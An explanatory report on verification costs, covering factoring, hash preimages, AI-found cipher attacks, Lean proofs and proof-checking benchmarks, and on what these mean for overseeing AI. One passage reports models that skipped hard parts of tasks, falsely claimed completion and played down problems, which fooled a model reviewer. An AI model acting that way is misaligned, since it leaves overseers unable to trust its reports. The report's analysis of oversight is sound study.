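# Cheap checks in cryptography, costly checks in science, strategy and code review

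## What it means to check an answer, and why overseeing AI depends on it

Overseeing an AI system consists largely of deciding which of its answers to accept, and some answers are much easier to check than others. Suppose someone asks a system to factor 8,051, which means finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. The system replies "83 and 97". The person can check this with one multiplication, without trusting the system or knowing how it found the numbers, and the same check would work for a number with hundreds of digits. Suppose the person then asks whether a forty-page research plan is sound, and the system replies that it is and gives reasons. The person can read the reasons, look up some references, ask a colleague, or fund the work and wait a few years. The last option means paying for the research itself, and even then the person may not know whether the plan was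 sound, since a sensible plan can fail through bad luck.

In this report, the *solver* is the person or AI system that produces an answer, and the *overseer* is the person or AI system that must decide whether to accept it. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a multiplication or a panel of reviewers. Studies of oversight also have an *experimenter*, who runs the study and scores both solver and overseer, often with information the overseer lacks. A *witness* is extra information that makes a claim quick to confirm. For example, confirming that 8,051 is not a prime number is tedious from scratch but takes one division if the witness 83 is provided.

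### Problems that come with a witness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines the class through a "checking relation" R(w, y), where w is the question and y is a proposed witness. The answer to w must be "yes" exactly when R(w, y) is true for some y whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of w. A computer must also be able to evaluate R in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, if the question is whether a number a has a factor strictly between 1 and a, the witness is a number b, and R(a, b) is true when b is such a factor.

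The definition requires a witness only for "yes" answers. For example, the question might be whether a long logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true or false to its variables. An assignment that works is a witness. When none works, nobody knows of a kind of short witness that would prove this for every such formula, and Cook notes that complexity theorists doubt one exists. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and whether P and NP are the same is an open question.

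The theory of NP applies to a problem only after someone has written down the relation R. Judging whether a research plan is sound falls outside NP because no one has written down such a relation, not because the problem is harder than factoring. NP covers only problems that people have already identified as checkable, so we cannot use results about NP to estimate how much of human work is checkable.

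Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, argues that for many of the questions people seriously study, they expect to recognise a solution efficiently once they have one. In an interview for The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner* (2026), he asks why anyone would start looking for something they could never recognise. His best example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It produces billions of collisions a second, and fewer than one in a million bear on the open questions, so physicists had to write programs that decide on the spot which data to keep. Those programs are an explicit test for possible new knowledge. His case from politics is weaker. He reasons that governments choose between actions every day, so they must have efficient criteria for preferring some to others. But daily use doesn't show that those criteria identify the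 better action, which is what an overseer needs.

Cook is more guarded, saying that a fast method for every NP problem would extend to designing aircraft wings, devising physical theories or composing music only as far as someone could find an efficient way of recognising a good result. He adds that the method would help people test possible ways of recognising one, but someone would still have to propose them.

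### Training needs a checker too

An overseer needs a checker to decide whether to act on an AI system's answer, but developers need one earlier, to produce the system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checker accepts some kinds of wrong answer, the algorithm makes those more likely too.

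Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build such a training environment. From this comes "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
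2. Speed: a checker can judge any given solution in a few seconds.
3. Scale: it can judge many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: its verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it can rank several solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Factoring has the first four and lacks the fifth, since 84 is no closer to being a factor of 8,051 than 20 is. Wei's remedy is to average pass-or-fail results over many problems. For the research plan, almost the reverse is true. A panel can rank ten plans, but its members may disagree, they take days, and nobody knows how well their ranking matches the plans' merit.

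Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so their record can't establish that such tasks are harder to train for. The law also predicts that AI will solve only those easily verified tasks that are possible to solve. The factors of a very large number are easy to check, for example, but RSA encryption depends on finding them being out of reach in practice.

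For tasks without an automatic check, developers have often used human approval as the score. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected this to fail at some point because AI can attempt increasingly hard tasks, while people's ability to evaluate them reliably does not keep up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, add that training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

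Ryan Greenblatt reports that this already happens. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that skipped the harder parts of a task, claimed to have finished, and played down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks and ones a program cannot easily check. Using a separate copy of the model as a reviewer helped only partly. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewer's scores were sometimes a poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. This is one researcher's experience on unusually demanding work, mainly with two models since replaced by newer ones. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that this particular behaviour would shrink greatly within a year, but expected something like it to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not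 much easier than doing.

### Preparing the answer beforehand

The time needed to check an answer, relative to the time needed to find it, varies widely. A finished Sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Testing a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, Wei's example, takes years, though proposing it takes only a moment.

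People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and with a good set of tests, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the marking of "name a Dutch soccer player", but it may omit a correct answer.

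Whether an answer can be checked depends on who is checking it. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with tests anyone can run from a set of problems that only someone with privileged information can mark. In a study, an experimenter with an answer key can score a model, but the study is meant to help us understand the oversight of working systems, where the overseer has no answer key for a new question.

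An experimenter can know the answer to a very hard problem by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. This is called a *planted solution*. In *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, Hen (2026) multiplies two prime numbers and writes out the steps of the multiplication as a logical formula in which the digits of the product are fixed and the digits of the primes are unknown. Any values of the unknowns that make the formula true give a factorisation. Hen controls the difficulty with one setting, the length of the primes in binary digits (bits). Two 8-bit primes give 3,264 constraints before simplification, and two 27-bit primes give 494,262. Hen ran two leading programs for solving such formulas on primes of 8 to 27 bits. Each extra bit roughly doubled the median running time, which reached about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) at the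 top of that range. Comparing the output with the planted primes takes almost no time. The difficulty depends on the method, though, and software written specially for factoring would factor numbers this small almost at once.

A *known-answer ladder* is a series of problems like Hen's that rise in difficulty and have answers the experimenter knows or can check exactly. Researchers want ladders that reach past human ability because people can label examples reliably only up to some level of difficulty, and researchers want to know how a model trained below that level behaves above it. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is how well a model trained only on easy problems does on harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of training on planning problems with three steps and testing on problems with five. Measuring this generalization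 requires answers to the hard problems, which a ladder supplies. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of training weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grew.

The problems on Hen's ladder get harder to solve, but checking an answer is a multiplication on every rung, so the ladder hardly tests overseers. Leike said a test of overseers would need real-world tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate unaided and have a known right answer. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, so he proposed planting an error instead of a solution. The experimenter has a subtle flaw put into a real answer, then shows evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without help from an AI assistant. In an early trial with summaries of texts, people who had AI-written critiques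 found more flaws. A member of Leike's audience objected that an assistant might detect traces of the tampering instead of the error itself, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and shared mistakes

Factoring is a *crisp task*, one with clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of proving a mathematical result. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the output, such as an account of what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to oversee. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding.

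The problem is *hard-to-supervise tasks*, on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of their examples is judging how much an experiment reveals about whether a future model will deceive its developers. Ordinary disagreement among reviewers is at least visible, and a larger panel can average some of it out. When all the reviewers make the same mistake, they agree, and a larger panel only adds confidence in the wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 dislodged the idea. The delay was tolerable in physics, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be in alignment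 research, where the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes a mistaken judgment of safety.

How much of the work is like this is in dispute. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) concedes that a good part of a year's research on hard fuzzy tasks brought little progress. But Leike argues that researchers have already made many areas of alignment measurable, that they could write and refine scoring guides for others, and that people will still be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher about as good as they are. Against this, Bowkis and colleagues point to the judgment buried in work that looks crisp. An AI system that searches another for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read what it finds, and a clean score at the end does not check those choices. (Leike also holds that evaluating is generally easier than producing, which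 others contest.)

Since one piece of work can have crisp and fuzzy parts, it is seldom useful to ask whether a whole field is checkable. Narrower questions, put to one answer at a time, get further:

- What exactly is the claim? "83 divides 8,051" and "this is the fastest way to factor 8,051" are different claims, and the multiplication bears only on the first.
- Who can check it: anyone, a specialist, or only an experimenter with the key?
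- What does the check cost beside producing the answer? For Hen's largest formulas the solver spends hours and the checker an instant, while for the bison diet the proportion runs the other way.
- How often does the check err? The figure that matters most for oversight is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. For a multiplication done properly it is zero. For a panel of reviewers somebody has to measure it, which takes a supply of answers that the experimenter already knows to be wrong. Checkers also turn away good answers, and a panel that rejected everything would have a perfect false acceptance rate and no use.
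- What does the check leave unexamined? A program that passes its tests has shown how it behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try.

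## Factoring and hash preimages: answers that one computation settles

A person can factor 8,051 by hand using *trial division*, which means dividing it by each prime number in turn until one goes in exactly. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder. The next prime, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking this result takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

A quicker method works here. The first square above 8,051 is 90² = 8,100, which is larger by 49, or 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The method works on the first attempt because 83 and 97 are close together, but for most numbers it is slower than trial division. The check is the same multiplication whichever method the solver used.

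Programs that factor very large numbers also look for two squares, but they need only a pair whose difference is a multiple of the number, and they build that pair by multiplication. To factor 1,649, for example, a program could start with 41², which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43², which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 is 114 more than 1,649, 114² leaves that remainder too, and 114² − 80² must be a multiple of 1,649. That difference equals 34 × 194, so 34 may share a factor with 1,649. In fact, 17 divides both, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

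### How the two costs grow

The fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the *number field sieve*. It collects such pieces by the billion, then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination that makes a square. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* gives its approximate running time for a number N as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length, though far more slowly than the cost of trial division, which goes up tenfold for every two digits added.

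An overseer can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors, which takes about n² small multiplications for two n-digit numbers with the schoolbook method. A standard test can also check that the factors are prime, in about n³ steps per round. A number that isn't prime passes a random round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing forty rounds is below one in 10^24. Doubling the length of the numbers makes multiplication take about four times as many steps and the primality test about eight times as many. Factoring with the number field sieve takes about a billion times as many steps when the number to be factored grows from 1,024 to 2,048 binary digits.

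| Length of the number in bits | Work to factor it (896 bits = 1) | Work to multiply its factors (896 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 1 |
| 928 | 2.4 | 1.07 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 1,536 | 3 million | 2.9 |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | 5.2 |

The middle column is calculated from the formula, which ignores memory limits and smaller terms, so its larger entries are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

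We can see how much computation factoring takes from the RSA numbers, a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA began publishing in 1991. Each is the product of two large primes, like the public keys in the company's encryption scheme. *New RSA number factored* explains that the figure in a name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260.

The largest RSA number that anybody has publicly factored is RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Weis (2026) published its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, having found them on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one GPU running for 30 years, or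 roughly 950 million seconds. An ordinary processor can multiply the two factors together in less than a millionth of a second, so finding them took at least 10^15 times as much machine time as checking them.

This ratio is rough because GPUs and ordinary processor cores do different amounts of work per second. The last record whose team reported the work in core-years was RSA-250, an 829-bit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports a total of about 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 spent collecting the pieces and 250 on the system of equations. Measured in time on the same kind of processor, the ratio is close to 10^17.

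A home computer can factor small numbers. Stamm-Wilbrandt timed one factoring program on a desktop machine, and it took one second for a 59-digit number, 70 seconds for 79 digits, about an hour and a half for 100 digits and nearly 14 hours for 110. A different program, running on all the machine's cores, factored the 100-digit number in under eight minutes. Anyone who reports such times therefore has to name the software.

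### Finding an input with a given hash

A *hash function* turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256 bits. It turns "hello" into a string beginning 00101100 and "Hello" into one beginning 00011000, and the remaining bits are just as unrelated. A *cryptographic* hash function is quick to compute, but nobody can feasibly run it backwards or find two inputs with the same output. An input that produces a particular output is a *preimage* of that output.

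Nobody has published a practical way to find a SHA-256 preimage faster than trying inputs one after another. Matching all 256 bits would take about 2^256 tries, a number with 78 digits. An experimenter can set an easier task, such as finding any input whose hash begins with k zero bits. Each try then has about a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the search takes about 2^k tries on average. Checking a proposed input takes one hash computation.

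The solver needs about 1.05 million tries when k = 20 and about 1.1 trillion when k = 40. At a million hashes per second, the search takes about a second for k = 20 and almost 13 days for k = 40, while the check takes a millionth of a second in both cases. Each extra bit doubles the expected work, which gives the experimenter finer control over difficulty than most problems offer. But a solver has about a 37% chance of still searching after 2^k tries, and about a 5% chance after three times as many, so one run at each level is a poor measurement.

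The difficulty of factoring and of finding hash preimages can be roughly compared. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit number, the length of RSA-260, at the same security level as a 74-bit secret key, which an attacker would have to find by trying up to 2^74 keys. That is about as hard as finding an input whose hash starts with 74 zero bits. Nobody has proved that either problem must take this much computation, and AI developers' disclosures of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 make the lack of proof harder to ignore. But a faster method would not change how either answer is checked.

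### Planting answers

The maker of a factoring problem the size of RSA-896 needs two secret primes of 448 bits each. About one odd number in 155 of that length is prime, so the maker tests random odd numbers until two pass, then multiplies them. This takes a laptop well under a minute, while a solver needs some 30 GPU-years to factor the product. Similarly, the maker of a hash problem picks a random secret of m bits and publishes its hash. A solver who knows the length needs about half of 2^m tries on average to find the secret.

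The maker has to choose the primes with some care. If they are too close together, the trick with 90² and 7² works on the large number too. The factors of RSA-896 are within 2% of each other, but they still differ by about 10^133, so the trick would take hopelessly long. A long number with a flaw can be easier to factor than a short one without a flaw. *Is RSA broken?* gives AI agents numbers of increasing length, from 48 to 512 bits, and a separate set of eight flawed keys of 1,024 to 2,048 bits that it lists as achievable.

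A puzzle maker who plants an answer, by choosing it first and building the problem around it, knows that an answer exists and roughly how hard it is to find. Checking a factorization doesn't require a planted answer, because anyone can multiply the factors. In 2019 the engineer Eric Lu found a factor of a Mersenne number (one less than a power of two) that nobody had planted, and one division confirms it. Planting is more useful for puzzles with many conditions, because conditions written at random may contradict each other.

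*ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) has 64 puzzles, each in an easy and a hard version. An AI system has to translate each puzzle from English into an *answer set program*, which lists the conditions a solution must meet so that a general-purpose search program can find one. In one easy puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Alice says Bob is a knave, Bob says Alice and Charlie are either both knights or both knaves, and Charlie says Alice is a knight. A reader can confirm that Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves by checking the three statements.

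Many of the hard versions have planted solutions. Each puzzle, easy or hard, has a *validator*, a short program that checks proposed solutions and accepts any that meet every condition. An earlier benchmark compared the text of the AI's program with a reference program, and its makers reported that this rejected three out of four correct programs that were written differently. The AI system never sees Szeider's validators, so it has to test its work in other ways.

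An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved all 128 problems in every run. On the hard versions, it executed code between 3.7 and 26 times per problem, averaged over three runs. Szeider counted how many of seven kinds of reasoning each puzzle involved, but this count did not predict how many executions the agent needed. Someone arranging puzzles into levels of increasing difficulty therefore has to measure how hard each level is, whereas the difficulty of each level of hash problems is known in advance.

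This check can also go wrong in more ways than a multiplication can. A planted solution shows that a puzzle has an answer, but if the task is to find the best answer, someone still has to work out which answer is best. The validator tests only the solution the AI's program produced, so a program with a wrong rule passes if the rule made no difference to that puzzle. The model that solved the puzzles had also helped Szeider write them. Szeider supervised the writing, but if the model misread a sentence in the same way both times, its validator would accept the wrong answer.

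For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 tasks as programs that generate new problems on demand, with more than 10^15 possible problems per task by their count. The tasks range from arithmetic on lists to Sudoku and the n-queens puzzle, which involves placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. For the constraint puzzles, ordinary solving software finds every valid answer before the model gets the problem, and the model scores if its answer is one of them.

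Finding every solution beforehand allows exact marking even when a problem has many answers, but it limits the experimenter to problems they can solve completely. The chessboards therefore have 4 to 12 squares a side, and the logic formulas have 3 to 8 variables. A planted problem, which is built around an answer chosen in advance, can be much too hard for its maker to solve.

The length of an answer also limits how hard the problems in a ladder can get. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, takes 2^n − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens (word fragments) a move, eight disks need about 3,060 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues leave out problems whose shortest answer is too long for a model's output, because a failure on those would reflect the output limit. On the ten hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model since overtaken, averaged about 56%.

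### Why the overseer does not have to trust the solver

No wrong pair of numbers has the right product, so checking proposed factors by multiplying them has a false acceptance rate of zero in principle. In practice, a computer can fail, someone can miscopy a digit, or whoever writes the check can forget to rule out 1 and the number itself as factors. Repeating the check on another machine with different software catches most of these errors.

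The check needs to cover the whole answer. The factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896. An overseer could check this on paper, but any two numbers with those endings would pass, so a solver could cheat by immediately writing down such a pair.

A persuasive argument doesn't help a solver here, because the check takes only the numbers as input. The product of 83 and 101 is 8,383, whatever argument the solver attaches. In training, a model can raise its score only by finding more factors or by tampering with the program that multiplies them.

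The overseer also does not need to understand how the solver found the answer. On 3 September 2026 Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divides RSA-260. The next day Hall pointed out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone could confirm this with one division. Lu had said little about the method beyond a remark about paper and pencil, and Hall presumed that Lu had tried randomly chosen primes until one worked, seemingly without AI.

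That was a bad guess, as there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. Lu published the real method on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran the number field sieve on GPUs, and AI coding agents helped to write and tune the software. The run collected 8.3 billion distinct pieces and used about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Readers who did the division on the first day were right to accept the factor, but the division could not have shown them how Lu found it or what the run cost.

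### What the check leaves out

How a model found the factors can matter a great deal to an experimenter, even though it makes no difference to someone whose messages an attacker can now read. The factors of RSA-250 have been public since 2020, so a model that has memorised them will pass the multiplication check without factoring anything. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues generate new problems, and Szeider distributes the benchmark as an encrypted file to keep it out of training data. A correct factor is also weak evidence that the code that produced it is correct. Claude's adaptation of the factoring software may contain mistakes that did not affect the result for RSA-896.

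Checking the factors also doesn't settle whether a number was worth factoring. RSA-896 is a challenge number, so its factors don't decrypt anyone's messages. The argument for using 30 GPU-years to factor it is that the work helps people estimate how much computation it would take to attack the 1,024-bit keys that some old systems may still use. That argument depends on extrapolating from 896 bits to 1,024, and on how many such keys are left.

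Claims about factoring methods are harder to settle than claims about the factors of a particular number. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor keys of that length. RSA-1024 remains unfactored, and even if someone had its factors, multiplying them would not show how much it cost to find them.

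Later in November 2026 a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor large numbers quickly on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identified six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the company Ledger, noted that the papers only proved the existing sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions earlier analyses needed. Anyone with a fast method could prove it in a second by publishing the factors of RSA-2048. But they might prefer to keep the method secret, so the lack of published factors doesn't refute the rumour. *Is RSA broken?* would therefore change its verdict on RSA-2048 given either factors that anyone can multiply or a confirmed disclosure from recognised cryptographers, which most readers would have to take on trust.

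Negative claims can also be hard to check, though factoring makes it unusually easy. Suppose a solver claims that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80. An overseer could repeat the 22 divisions by primes, but it is quicker to confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051 and that both factors are prime. Because a number has only one prime factorisation, the same two factors that show 8,051 is composite also prove that it has no factor in that range.

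Nobody knows of anything similar for hashes. Some cryptographic questions have no quick check for either answer, but this one lacks a quick check only when the answer is no. Hashing a proposed input once shows whether it produces a given hash, but confirming by search that no 40-bit input does so takes 1.1 trillion hashes. The same search over 256-bit inputs is infeasible. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 37% of its possible outputs have no preimage that is exactly 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to identify even one of them.

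## Cipher attacks and machine-checked proofs: results a machine can only partly check

A machine can fully check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors. For many other results in cryptography and mathematics, it can check only part of the claim, and people have to judge the rest.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in July or shortly before, each using roughly $100,000 of computing. One targets HAWK, a *digital signature scheme*, which lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can confirm who signed them. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack cuts the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key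 from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to recover, and nobody had deployed the scheme, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with a 128-bit key, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Claude's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It is still impractical, because the attacker must first get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

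### Attacks that run and attacks that only exist on paper

Anthropic released code that carries out the HAWK attack. A sceptic can test it without knowing the mathematics behind HAWK by generating a new key, giving the program only the public half, and checking whether it returns the secret half.

Nobody can run the AES attack, so people can check it only by going through the analysis. Claude took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident in it. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went, so a specialist would probably have been quicker. Still, checking the attack took longer than finding it, which is the reverse of factoring. The size of the gain is also partly a matter of judgment, since the range from 200 to 800 reflects different ways of counting the running time.

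| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps | Yes |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 steps | Under an hour on a desktop | Yes |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen messages, too slow to run | 200 to 800 times faster, still too slow to run | No |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices. Anthropic was much more confident of this attack than of the one on AES, because its researchers could pick a random key and watch the program recover it. They still did not know exactly how much data the attack needs, or why some keys are harder to recover than others. A successful run shows that an attack works on the keys somebody tried. Researchers need many runs to measure the resources it uses on average, and they need analysis to estimate those resources at sizes too large to run. The claim that HAWK's full-sized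 keys must double in length rests on that kind of analysis.

### What a Lean proof settles

A formal proof can replace much of the expert reading. Mathematicians or AI systems can write a proof in *Lean*, a programming language, in enough detail for a small program to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Unless that program has a bug, the conclusion of any proof it accepts follows from the definitions and axioms, however long or obscure the proof is and whatever its author's reputation.

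The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,051 is not prime and writes the claim as "there are whole numbers a and b with a × b = 8,051". Lean would accept a proof with a = 1 and b = 8,051. The proof is valid, but a similar one exists for every prime number, because the statement leaves out the condition that a and b must both be greater than 1. A reader can easily spot this omission in one line, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

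Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The theorem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. In larger tables, both formulas combine the same products, each using one number from every row and column, and differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no small *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026).

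Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. A reader who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of those lines, but must read the final statement and every definition it uses, including the definitions of a circuit and its size. For example, if the definition allowed circuits to use only the constants 0 and 1, Lean would confirm a weaker statement than Valiant's conjecture.

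Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did this kind of reading for another AI-written proof, published in October. OpenAI's model had found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its conditions involves three variables. Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem, so Lean had checked a slightly different theorem. The weaker limit was enough for the paper's main conclusion, but it took an expert to notice the difference and see that it didn't matter.

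Lean also doesn't assess how important a theorem is. Proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP, the question about ordinary computers, because an arithmetic circuit must give the right formula for whatever numbers go in, using only addition and multiplication, while an ordinary computer can manipulate the digits in any way. The two problems are easy to confuse, so a reader who knows only that Lean accepted the proof could draw the wrong conclusion from it, even though the proof is correct.

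### Checking whether anyone understands the proof

No mathematician had read Anthropic's proof all the way through when the company posted it. With the Lean version, a full human reading matters much less for establishing that the theorem is true. It still matters for later work, such as explaining which idea made the proof work or judging whether it would help with P versus NP.

A person can also check a proof without understanding it. Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he was given a difficult handwritten proof as a new graduate student in 1985. He worked through it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. He says he understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof of it.

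Academic conferences now face this problem on a large scale. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The 2027 conference limits each author to five submissions. Authors give their names, make their papers public and send a video in which one of them explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

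The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. The committee has thus made understanding a condition of acceptance, separate from the correctness of the proof. But a recording is a weak test of understanding. The committee worries about authors who cannot answer basic questions, and reviewers cannot ask any during a recorded talk. AI may also help prepare the slides, so an author could rehearse an explanation as shallow as the one Fortnow had in 1985.

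A live examination would be harder to fake. In a statement that appears in Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty urges departments to consider at most three of a job candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. This takes an hour or more of several experts' time for each candidate, and a conference could hardly do the same for every submission. STOC's committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the public list has 1,665 even with the limit of five. The committee describes its rules as experiments.

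### Finding faulty steps in ordinary proofs

Most proofs are in ordinary language, and so are most of the arguments an overseer has to judge. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models find the faulty steps in such proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They had three leading models of the time write solutions, in numbered steps, to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems, most of which ask for an argument instead of a single number. They did not plant any errors, so every mistake was one a model had made.

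Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, then marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with access to the official answers. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a result without properly justifying it. They rejected 780 steps. Producing this answer key for the experiment, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step. Most of that work would have to be repeated for a new set of proofs.

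With the key in place, 29 models marked the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 87% across the share of sound steps it accepted and the share of faulty steps it rejected. Pandit and colleagues publish two such averages for each model, from which we can work out false acceptance rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 21% of the faulty steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, about 90%. Newer models have overtaken all of these. The weak checkers approved almost everything rather than guessing at random, so someone who looked only at how often they approved sound steps would have thought them excellent.

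In one typical miss, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. A human marker objected that the equality held at only one point, but the checking model passed the step without mentioning the gap. Lean would have rejected the step, because a proof for one input does not have the form of a proof for all inputs.

More computation helped when a model used it to think for longer. One open model, gpt-oss-120B, rose from 61 to 75 on a combined score that penalizes uneven checking. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking has to proceed step by step, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one. Another possible reason is that repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

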